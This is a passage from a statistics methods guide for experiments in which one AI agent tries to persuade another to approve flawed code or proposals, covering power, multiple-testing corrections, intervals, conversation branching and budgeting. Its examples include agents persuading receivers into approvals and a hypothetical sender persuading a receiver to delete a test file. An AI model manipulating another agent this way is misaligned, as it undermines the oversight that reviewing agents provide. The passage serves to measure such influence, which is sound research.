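In the scheduling test, persuasion made a large difference to the sender's score with every receiver, but the direction varied between receivers. The pooled effect has a 95% interval of −2.1 to +1.5, which on its own would suggest that persuasion makes practically no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, which senders with instructions to persuade often turned down, and the negotiation ended without a meeting. The other two receivers gave way more often.

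The data-protection result is also misleading, but less so. The pooled effect of 16 points has a standard error of 0.6, but the effects for the 18 pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their individual standard errors are at most about 3 points, so nearly all of this spread reflects real differences between pairs. Reporting the spread next to the average would show readers that the 16 points may not apply to a particular pair.

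### The price of many tests

The 216 tests come from 18 pairs, three tactics and four environments. If no sender had any influence, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 11 significant results. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/216 ≈ 0.00023.

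An estimate then has to be at least 3.68 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the sample-size formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85 becomes (3.68 + 0.84)² ≈ 20.4, so the study needs about 2.6 times as many runs.

| Number of tests | Standard errors needed | Runs per arm for 5% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 430 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 580 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 760 |
| 54 | 3.31 | 950 |
| 216 | 3.68 | 1,130 |

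The first few extra tests increase the required number of runs the most. Going from 1 test to 12 adds about 330 runs per arm, while going from 54 to 216 adds about 180. If a researcher corrects for 216 tests but keeps 430 runs per arm, power falls from 80% to 19%.

Two other corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. *Holm's method* sorts the p-values from the m tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

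The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the effects the study reports. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. Unlike the other two methods, it assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

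Take ten invented tests, of which the last three have p-values above 0.2:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
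| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Bonferroni finds one effect, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg six. Without correction there would be seven.

Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is greatest when most of the effects are clear. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for such tests, compares all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without correction, their p-values would have been between 0.02 and 0.03. Bonferroni would have multiplied these by 36, giving adjusted values above 0.6. Holm's values were much lower because the other 33 comparisons were clearly significant, which left only three to correct for.

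Holm's method is appropriate if a report will name a particular model as easy to manipulate, because a single false positive does harm. Controlling the false discovery rate is more suitable for choosing pairs for a second, larger experiment, because it misses fewer real effects and a few false positives only waste some runs.

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs needed is to plan fewer tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents on 100 prediction-market questions. None of the ten pairwise differences was significant after Bonferroni correction. A single comparison named in advance as the main test would have needed no correction.

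Fernandez and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing in *CogArena*, which has 39 tests of whether an agent behaves as people do, with two to five of them in each session. They reason that each test addresses its own question. To measure how often an agent passes by chance, they also scored one that presses random keys. It passed 15 of 384 tests (4%) over 100 sessions. An influence study can run a similar check by randomly splitting each cell's comparison runs into two halves and testing the difference between them. About 5% of these uncorrected tests should be significant.

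### What low power does to published effects

Low power also distorts the effects that a study does find. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two kinds of error among significant results. A *type M* error is an exaggerated magnitude, and a *type S* error is an estimate with the wrong sign. Both can be calculated from the true effect and the standard error. The table does this for a comparison rate of 5%, using the normal approximation:

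| True effect, points | Runs per arm | Power | Average significant estimate, points | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6% | 7.6 | 7.6 times | 19% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 8.1 | 4.0 times | 6% |
| 5 | 100 | 27% | 9.5 | 1.9 times | 0.2% |
| 5 | 430 | 80% | 5.6 | 1.1 times | Almost none |

With 100 runs per arm, an estimate has to exceed about 6 or 7 points to be significant, so a true effect of 1 point can reach significance only through a large error. That error can go in either direction. In nearly one in five of the significant results, the sender appears to make the receiver more resistant when it actually makes it slightly less so. (The exaggeration column gives the average size of significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect.)

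Exaggerated estimates also lead later studies to use too few runs. Suppose a first study with 100 runs per arm reports the typical significant estimate of 9.5 points when the true effect is 5. A second team that plans for 9.5 points will calculate that it needs about 150 runs per arm. With that many runs, its power to detect the true effect is about 38%, so the replication will probably fail to detect the sender's influence. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice than for the effect found by an earlier small study.

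Correcting for many tests reduces false positives, but it also makes significant estimates overstate the true effect by more, because it raises the threshold for significance. Suppose influence raises approval from 5% to 15%, and a study with 100 runs per arm corrects for 216 tests. The estimate has to exceed 15.4 points to be significant, which happens about 10% of the time. The significant estimates average 17.4 points, while the true effect is 10 points.

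In the methods review, persuasion had a significant effect in 5 of the 18 pairs. The average effect was 31 points in those five pairs and 10 points across all 18, so a summary that included only the significant results would triple the apparent effect. The gap mostly reflects real differences between pairs rather than exaggerated estimates, since the five estimates are between 5 and 8 standard errors from zero. Smith and colleagues publish the estimates for all 18 pairs, so readers can calculate the full average.

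### Tests that cannot succeed

A test with a very small sample may have little chance of detecting its target effect. One *CogArena* task asks agents which people a self-driving car should spare. People favour those who are crossing lawfully in 68% of choices. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that detecting a preference of this size would take about 50 choices, but each session has six. An agent can pass only if it favours the lawful side all six times. An agent with the human preference would do so with probability 0.68⁶, or about 10%.

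The agents passed in 3 of the 17 sessions that allowed the test, slightly more than the one or two passes expected from an agent that fully shares the human preference. The low pass rate therefore does not show that the agents fail to share it.

Another test in the same task had four choices per session. Even if all four go the same way, the one-sided p-value is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so no agent could pass. Fernandez and colleagues found this in a power audit and removed the test. The data to fix the lawfulness test may already exist. Each model had ten sessions, which would contain 60 choices if all were complete. Analysing these choices together, with allowance for dependence within sessions, would give far more power than grading each session separately.

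### Intervals when approvals are rare

The sample-size formula and the usual confidence interval both assume that estimates follow a normal distribution and that the study estimates its standard error well. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that relying on these assumptions works badly with small samples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal.) In their simulated tests with 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

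The problem is worse when the true approval rate is near zero, as it is in the comparison arm of many influence experiments. If the true rate is 5%, the usual interval from 100 runs contains it only 88% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with two approvals or fewer. The standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so a sample with too few approvals gives both an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

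When the receiver approves nothing in either arm, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. This happened repeatedly in the study by Smith and colleagues. For example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as sender and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as receiver in the methods review, the receiver approved nothing in 100 runs of each arm, so the published effect of persuasion is 0.0000 with a standard error of 0.0000. Smith and colleagues sensibly give no interval for such pairs and leave them out of their counts of significant results.

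The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem. It includes every true rate p that could plausibly have produced the observed rate, meaning every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. The standard error is calculated from each candidate p instead of the observed rate, so it does not fall to zero when the observed rate is 0%. For no approvals in 100 runs, the interval is 0% to 3.7%. With 100 runs and a true rate of 5%, the interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time.

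The statistician Robert Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two arms into an interval for the difference between them. For the pair with no approvals, it gives an effect between −3.7 and +3.7 points, so the data rule out a large effect of persuasion but not a small one. With 5 approvals in one arm and 10 in the other, out of 100 runs each, it gives −2.6 to +13.0 points, compared with −2.3 to +12.3 from the usual formula. These two intervals are similar because both arms have enough approvals.

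Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for comparing two groups, mainly because it is easier to program. The prior makes every approval rate equally likely. After s approvals in n runs, the posterior for the rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. The researcher draws a few thousand values from each arm's posterior, subtracts them in pairs, and uses the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. In their simulations with 3 to 100 observations per group, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should.

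*Fisher's exact test* is another option for small counts. It guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the true rate is usually lower, which reduces power. A common approximation adds about 2/δ runs per arm to the number the formula gives. For 5% against 10%, that is 40 more runs per arm, for a total of roughly 470 per arm.

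## Which methods make a small effect easier to detect?

Detecting a rise in approvals from 5% to 10% takes about 430 runs per arm if the runs are independent. A researcher who cannot do that many can often get the same precision from fewer runs by removing variation unrelated to the sender or by using information the study already collects.

### Pairing

The simplest way to remove variation is to run both arms on the same items and with the same ordered pair, then analyse the differences. If outcomes in each arm have variance σ² and the two outcomes in a pair have correlation r, then

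variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

Without pairing, the difference between two runs has variance 2σ². If paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4σ², so the study needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

Approval decisions cannot reach such a high correlation when the two rates differ by much. In the best case for 5% against 10%, every item approved without influence is also approved with it, and influence wins over another 5%. The difference is then 1 in 5% of pairs and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475 instead of 0.1375. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. The best case helps small effects most:

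| Approval rates | Runs per arm, unpaired | Runs per arm, best possible pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 780 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 310 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 150 |
| 5% and 20% | 72 | 45 |

Real gains are smaller, because two runs of the same item still differ by chance. Suppose approval probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across items and the sender has no effect. With one run per item in each arm, the correlation is only 1/3, so pairing removes a third of the variance. Averaging several runs per item raises the correlation. On HumanEval, Wang gives a standard error of 6 points for a typical comparison with neither pairing nor averaging, and 1 to 2 points with both. (One example in Miller understates the gain. For a correlation of 0.5 it gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.)

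Pairing does not make a small effect easier to detect if all items are equally likely to end in approval, or if the researcher applies the unpaired formula to paired data.

A study of repeated games illustrates both a paired and an unpaired design. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether agents switch between two actions less often if they exchange a short, non-binding message before each round. They ran 100 ten-round games with messages and 100 without for each of 96 combinations of four models, four games and six descriptions of the situation.

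Both arms contain the same combinations, so differences between models or games cancel out. But individual games with messages aren't paired with games without them, so the researchers resampled whole games separately in each arm. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%, an effect large enough to detect without further pairing.

For a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games with messages, using 20 games per combination. They presented each decision again with the same history but seven versions of the latest message, including the partner's real message, unrelated sentences and no message. They then compared versions of the same decision, averaged the differences within each game, and resampled whole games.

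In the follow-up experiment, which used 480 games, the real message lowered the chance of switching for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, with a margin of error of about 0.75 points. The published intervals for the main experiment imply a margin of about 1.1 points for the same model, from 4,800 games. The two experiments measure different effects, and the follow-up also used token probabilities, so pairing explains only part of the smaller margin.

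### Branching a conversation

The follow-up is an example of branching, which extends pairing from the item to the conversation so far:

1. Run a conversation up to a chosen point and save everything that affects what follows, including both agents' prompts and any files they have changed.
2. Make two copies. Add an influence message to one and a comparison message to the other.
3. Let both agents continue in each copy.
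4. Subtract the outcomes, and average the differences over many saved conversations.

Suppose outcomes have variance σ², a share h of which comes from events before the branch, and the message has the same effect after every history. The difference in outcome between a branch with the message and one without it then has variance 2σ²(1 − h). Branching later increases h but leaves less time for the message to have an effect. Branches from the same conversation share its history, so the independent unit is still the conversation.

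In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used branching to test whether the wording of a message matters when its content stays the same. Their agents played Werewolf, a game in which seven players discuss and vote on which of them is secretly a werewolf. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's speeches rewritten. The copies shared all model outputs up to the first rewritten speech.

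The researchers also replayed each day with no rewriting, and 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Without this control, they might have attributed all of those changes to the wording. Rewriting speeches in simpler or richer language changed about 2 percentage points more votes than the control did, and both intervals included zero. The gap was about 4 points when compared with a neutral paraphrase, partly because the paraphrase changed slightly fewer votes than the control. None of the differences remained significant after Holm's correction for 15 tests. The researchers rightly resampled whole games, because the study's 4,335 replays came from only 30 independent games.

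*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) continues the same saved history in three versions of a system: one intact, one with a broken part, and one with the part broken and then restored. If the restored version behaves like the intact one, the editing procedure is unlikely to have caused the difference between the intact and broken versions.

#### What a branch leaves out

Branching a game at one message measures only the effect of that message, which may be a small part of the sender's influence. For IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, Lorè and colleagues found that messages throughout the game reduced switching by 73.5 points. In the follow-up, the latest message changed switching by only −0.75 points (interval −1.54 to 0.00). All the saved histories came from games with messages, so earlier messages may already have made the agents' choices more stable. A researcher who tested only the latest message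 would have concluded that communication hardly affects this model.

The result also depends on which messages are written anew after the branch. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies and lets the model write new later replies, but keeps the user's recorded messages. In an influence experiment, the sender's recorded messages might then include a reply to an objection that the receiver no longer makes. Measuring the full effect on the conversation requires both agents to write new messages.

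Editing an old message raises a similar problem when agents can act on their surroundings. Suppose a sender persuades a receiver to delete a test file. If the researcher removes the message but leaves the file deleted, the transcript no longer shows why the file is missing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that such an edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. Measuring the total effect requires branching the run before the message is sent, so that the file can survive in the copy without the message.

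### Sharing the random numbers

Two identical copies of a conversation usually diverge because the software draws new random numbers for each. Using the same numbers in both copies removes some of this noise.

A sampler can choose a token by adding a separate random number to each token's log probability and picking the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Two copies of the model that use the same random numbers will pick the same token whenever their probabilities are identical, and usually when they are close.

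Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. The average difference in scores stays the same, but its variance falls by twice the covariance between the scores. Comparing two small Llama models on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction was as large as 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different ones. The models must also share a token vocabulary, which is always true in an influence experiment that uses the same receiver in both arms.

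#### Why the copies drift apart

The sender's changed message slightly alters the receiver's probabilities at every token, and each token is a chance for the copies to separate. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, derive a lower limit on the probability that they stay identical. If the probabilities of any set of next tokens differ by at most ε between the copies while they still agree, the limit after L tokens is

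((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᴸ

With ε = 0.01, the probability that the copies stay identical is at least 82% for 10 tokens and at least 14% for 100. After the first different token, the copies continue from different texts, so their token probabilities can differ more.

The two copies can also stop using the same random numbers. If the software takes random numbers in order from a single list and one copy's reply is a token longer than the other's, every later token in that copy uses a number that no longer matches. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, 2026) describes the same fault in population simulations, where an extra event in one scenario shifts all the later draws. Calculating each random number from a label for its event prevents this.

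Surio and colleagues apply this to language model agents that search for answers, labelling each number by turn, line and position within the line. They replayed searches with one decision changed and measured the correlation between the two outcomes:

| Random numbers | Correlation | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 98% |
| One seed for the whole run | 0.29 | 71% |
| Labelled by turn, line and position | 0.57 | 43% |

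The correlation was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered and 0.21 for those that mattered most. Sharing random numbers therefore works best for small effects, which are the hardest to detect.

Using the same random numbers in paired runs requires control over the language model's sampler, which commercial services rarely provide. Setting a seed in the experiment's own code is not enough. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a simulation of traders, the recorded seeds fixed the starting conditions and the order of actions but not the model's sampling. The paired differences therefore still contain sampling noise, as the paper acknowledges.

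If the coupling fails, the estimated effect is still right on average but less precise. Some other statistics depend on the coupling even on average, such as the share of pairs in which only the influenced copy approves. If the comparison copy approves 5% of the time and the influenced copy 10%, that share is 9.5% with independent draws and 5% with perfect coupling. The share in which only the comparison copy approves falls from 4.5% to 0%, so the difference between the two shares is 5 points either way.

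### Using the receiver's probabilities

If the receiver answers with a single token, the researcher can read the probability of "approve" directly instead of drawing one answer. Lorè and colleagues requested the log probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens and rescaled those for actions A and B to add up to one:

P(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B))

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two log probabilities. In 0.59% of the records one action was missing from the 20 tokens, so the researchers knew only a range for P(A) and used the end nearest to 50%.

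Recording the model's probability of approval at the end of each conversation, instead of sampling one answer, removes the noise of the final draw but keeps the variation between conversations. Suppose the average probability of approval is p, and two answers sampled at the end of the same conversation would have correlation ρ. A sampled answer has variance p(1 − p) and the probability has variance ρp(1 − p), so recording the probability multiplies the number of runs needed by ρ. To detect a difference between approval rates of 5% and 10%, the number falls from 430 per arm to 215 if ρ is 0.5, and to 43 if ρ is 0.1.

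Probabilities also reveal shifts that do not change the answer. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, removed or scrambled one message, kept everything else fixed, and compared the receiver's log probability for each answer. With Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% made a right answer wrong. The other 93% did not change whether the receiver was right, but they could still have shifted its probabilities. Researchers should convert shifts in log probability to ordinary probabilities before judging their size, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is large on a log scale but adds fewer than one approval per 1,000 decisions.

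Using token probabilities to measure influence largely fails when the receiver reasons before it answers. Once it has written "the code has a flaw, so I must reject it", the probability of approval is close to zero. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the receiver will write, and measuring that takes repeated runs. Forcing an immediate answer would avoid this problem, but it would test a receiver that doesn't reason first. Some commercial interfaces also don't provide token probabilities.

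Lowering the temperature changes the quantity being measured, so it is no substitute. At temperature zero, a receiver that answers in one token always gives its most likely answer. If its probability of approval rises from 5% to 10%, the effect disappears, because it rejects every time in both arms. A rise from 45% to 55% becomes a jump from never approving to always approving. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between a third and one, moving to temperature zero raises average accuracy from 67% to 75% and makes the variance between questions five times as large.

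### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

Some receivers lean towards approval before the sender writes anything. If chance puts more of them in the influence arm, the sender will look more persuasive than it is. Covariate adjustment corrects for such imbalances using a measurement taken before the treatment. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) proposed this method, now known as CUPED, for online experiments at companies such as Microsoft, where differences of a fraction of a percent can matter.

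Let Y be the receiver's final decision in a run and X its leaning before the sender's first message, for instance its stated confidence in the proposal. The adjusted outcome is

Y − θ(X − average of X over both arms)

*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows that the best coefficient is θ = cov(X, Y)/var(X), which multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and 0.8 removes 64%.

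Subtracting the first answer from the last is the same adjustment with θ fixed at 1, and it can do harm. If X and Y have the same variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r):

| Correlation between first and last answer | Variance of the change | Variance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40σ² | 0.91σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.40σ² | 0.36σ² |

Subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes when the correlation is below 0.5. This agrees with a general rule in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) that a coefficient lowers the variance only if it is between zero and twice its best value.

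Recent work on language models uses other covariates. *HERO* (2026) uses prompt features and takes their averages from earlier evaluation rounds, which contain far more data than the current one. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses the outputs of auxiliary models, which researchers can sample as often as they like. An influence study could run the receiver alone many times on each item to measure how it usually answers. But if both arms use the same items equally often, a covariate that depends only on the item cancels in the difference between arms, so any gain has to come from something that varies between runs.

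The main danger is adjusting for something the sender has already changed. If persuasion works by making the receiver more favourable in round 1, comparing only receivers with equal leanings after round 1 would remove most of the effect. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) warns of the same problem with measurements taken during training, which may reflect real differences in how two models learn. It therefore adjusts within each model separately. In an influence experiment, it is simpler to use only measurements from before the sender's first message.

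### Partial pooling

A study with many ordered pairs and few runs of each has a noisy estimate for every pair. Averaging them all hides real differences. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise, which treats the true effects of the pairs as draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It then pulls each estimate towards the mean:

pooled estimate = w × (pair's own estimate) + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

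Suppose that, across many pairs, the effects average 10 points with a standard deviation of 10. Two pairs both show an effect of 30 points, but one has more runs:

| | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Pair B | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 26 |

Pair A's estimate moves further because a noisy estimate of 30 is more likely to have come by chance from a pair with a smaller effect. This adjustment counteracts the exaggeration of effects in small studies.

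Pooling biases the estimates for unusual pairs toward the average. If pair A's true effect is 30, its pooled estimate will average 20 over repeated studies, and its typical error will be 11 points instead of 10. If its true effect is 15, the typical error falls from 10 points to less than 6. Averaged over all pairs, the typical error falls to 7, so pooling improves the estimates for most pairs but makes them worse for extreme ones. A researcher looking for the one receiver that is dangerously easy to persuade should look at the unpooled estimates too.

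Pooling can also make a pair's effect look significant because of data from other pairs. Suppose the average effect across pairs is 20 points, and a pair with no effect has the same standard error as pair A. Its 95% interval would be entirely above zero about 22% of the time. Such intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time across the population of pairs, but not for each pair.

Each pair's estimate can also be pulled towards the result predicted from its sender's and receiver's averages. This makes more sense than using the same mean for every pair in the negotiation game of Sadab and colleagues, where receivers differed greatly. Pair effects accounted for 3.0% of the variance and noise between games for 48.2%, so w is 0.20 for pairs with four games and 0.27 for pairs with six. If a sender gets $20 more from one receiver than predicted, the best guess is that about $4 of the excess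 would recur for a pair with four games, or about $5 for a pair with six.

All of this relies on a reasonable estimate of τ, and two or three pairs cannot provide one.

### Showing that an effect is small

An *equivalence test* can show that a sender has little influence, which a non-significant result does not establish. It checks whether the data rule out every effect beyond stated bounds. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the upper bound and one to rule out effects below the lower bound. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

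For 80% power when the true effect is zero, the bound has to be about 2.93 standard errors. If both arms have an approval rate of 5%, ruling out effects beyond 5 percentage points takes about 330 runs per arm, and ruling out effects beyond 2 percentage points takes about 2,040. The researcher should choose the bound before seeing the results, because any data will pass if the bound is wide enough.

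Sadab and colleagues used such a test to see whether the type of appeal changed how much receivers gave. The sender asked for money to help either one person or many people caught up in a crisis, and each appeal appeared in half of the games. The sender's instructions clearly changed its messages: it named a protagonist in 80% of turns about an individual and 44% of turns about a group. But receivers gave similar amounts, 19.8% of their $100 for the individual and 22.0% for the group.

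The difference is −0.07 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from −0.17 to 0.03. The test rules out effects beyond ±0.2 (p = 0.016) but not beyond ±0.15 (p = 0.092). A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about $6.50, nearly a third of the average amount given, so the test does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a fundraiser.

The weakest sender's technical failures all occurred in one condition, in 35 games about an individual. Without those games, d is −0.02, which strengthens the case for equivalence.

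#### Are the 1,049 games independent?

The test treats the games as independent, although the same agents and pairs played repeatedly. Ignoring such repetition usually makes the standard error too small, but here the error is too large, because each pair played equally often under both framings, apart from one missing game. A generous receiver therefore raises the average under both framings, and its generosity cancels out when the averages are subtracted.

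Sadab and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for the sender and the receiver. Its published interval implies a standard error of $1.45, compared with $2.02 when the games are treated as independent. With the smaller standard error, the data would also rule out effects beyond ±0.15 (p ≈ 0.03). Treating the games as independent was therefore cautious for an average over these fifteen agents.

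A claim about other agents needs a different calculation, because the framing might help some senders and hurt others. The effects for individual senders have a standard deviation of $7.75, almost exactly the $7.68 expected by chance. Treating each of the fifteen senders as one observation gives a standard error of $2.00, which still supports the ±0.2 bound (p ≈ 0.02) but not ±0.15. But the corresponding test for differences between receivers gives p = 0.05, so some receivers may respond to the framing in opposite directions. The equivalence test cannot rule that out because it tests only the average effect.

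## How should a limited budget be divided?

A researcher can make an estimate more precise by adding items, runs or graders, and can study longer conversations by adding rounds. The costs of these additions differ greatly, so the best design depends on cost as well as variance.

### What a run costs

Suppose a study has N items and runs each one M times in each arm. Then

total cost = N × (cost of a new item + M × cost of one run in each arm)

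The cost of an item covers writing the flawed code or scenario and checking that it works. The cost of a run covers everything the agents read and write, plus any grading.

Model providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes, including its reasoning). In December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page listed $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Smith and colleagues recorded 2.63 billion input tokens and 868 million output tokens over 54,489 conversations in their review and scheduling tests. That is about 48,000 input and 16,000 output tokens per conversation, which would cost $1.28 at those prices, or about $70,000 for all of them. (They used other models, so their actual bill was different.)

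A budget also needs a reserve. Pilot, discarded and superseded runs added 17% to the input tokens and 14% to the output tokens. Resource use may also vary between runs. The median conversation took 273 seconds, but the mean was about 507, so a budget based on the median could be much too low.

### Why long runs are expensive

Because the software resends the whole transcript at every turn, the agent at turn t rereads t − 1 messages. If every message has L tokens, this adds up over T turns to

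reread text = L × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = L × T(T − 1)/2

The agents therefore reread 28 messages in an 8-turn run and 2,016 in a 64-turn run. The longer run has 8 times as many new messages but requires 72 times as much rereading.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. It does not store the reply, so every run still gets a newly sampled one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text and $1 to reread it. The sender and the receiver have different instructions at the start of their prompts, so each needs its own cache. At each turn, an agent pays the storage price for the two messages added since its last turn and the lower price for everything before them. With 500-token messages, the cost of a run is:

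| Turns | Messages reread | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | $0.34 | $0.29 |
| 16 | 120 | $1.00 | $0.63 |
| 32 | 496 | $3.28 | $1.40 |
| 64 | 2,016 | $11.68 | $3.33 |

Caching hardly changes the price of a short run, because most of that price is for output, but it makes long runs much cheaper. Without caching, a 64-turn run costs 34 times as much as an 8-turn run. With caching, it costs only 11 or 12 times as much.

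Anthropic charges 2.5% of the normal input price to reread cached text with Claude Fable 5.2, 5% with Claude Opus 5.5, and 10% with most older models. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour. Runs of the same item start with the same instructions and documents, so it is cheaper to run them close together, before the cache expires.

OpenAI also halves its GPT-6 Astra prices for batches of requests that can wait. Because each reply depends on the previous message, a researcher would have to advance all the runs together, submitting one batch per turn. Dropping or summarising old messages would also save money, but it would change the message history available to the receiver, and therefore the treatment.

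### What grading costs

If software can read the receiver's decision, as in the review tests, grading the outcome is almost free. Human grading is much more expensive. Smith and colleagues paid their raters £3, £5 or £8 per transcript, depending on its length, plus bonuses. At £5 each, rating all 54,489 conversations would cost about £270,000, so people can realistically check only a sample.

With model graders, the researcher must choose between grading more runs and using more graders per run. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using five grader models, which scored conversations from three models, ten on each of 80 questions. For a fixed number of grader calls, the paper recommends giving each conversation to one grader, in rotation. Each grader then scores the same number of conversations, so differences in strictness between the five graders average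 out. Leaving aside differences between questions, the paper's variance estimates imply that rotation has 32% to 41% less variance than having all five graders score a fifth as many conversations.

This comparison leaves out the cost of running the conversations, which is unrealistic for influence experiments. Suppose a run costs $0.34 and each grading costs $0.06. With the variances that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Qwen 2.5 7B, five graders per run would give about half the variance of rotation for the same money. In either design, both arms should use the same mix of graders, so that a difference in graders' strictness is not mistaken for influence.

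### How many replicates per item?

The variance of the average effect is the item variance plus the run variance divided by M, all divided by N. Multiplying it by the total cost removes N, because doubling the number of items doubles the cost and halves the variance:

cost × variance = (c_item + M × c_run) × (σ²(item) + σ²(run)/M)

Here c_item is the cost of a new item and c_run is the cost of one run in each arm. After multiplying out, only two terms depend on M. One is M × c_run × σ²(item), which grows with M, and the other is c_item × σ²(run)/M, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

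M = √[(c_item/c_run) × (σ²(run)/σ²(item))]

If an item costs five times as much as a run in each arm, and the run variance is four times the item variance, the best M is √20, or about 4.5. It is not important to hit this number exactly:

| Runs per item, in each arm | Cost for the same precision, relative to the best whole number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.17 |
| 4 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.17 |
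| 20 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 6.07 |

Mustahsan and colleagues give simpler advice, which is to use as many items as possible for a fixed number of runs. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower when 400 runs are spread over 100 items than when they are spread over 10. This assumes that a new item costs nothing beyond its runs. But the item variance in the example is five times the run variance, so the best M would still be 1 if an item cost as much as five runs. Their advice is wrong when items are expensive and the effect is similar across items.

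Adding items rather than replicates also stops being an option when there are no more items, and only extra replicates can then reduce the noise. This matters most if each ordered pair needs its own estimate. With 18 pairs and the six review scenarios of Smith and colleagues, one run per scenario and pair would give 108 runs per arm for the overall average, but only six for each pair. They wanted separate estimates for each pair and environment, so it was reasonable to run each scenario 100 times.

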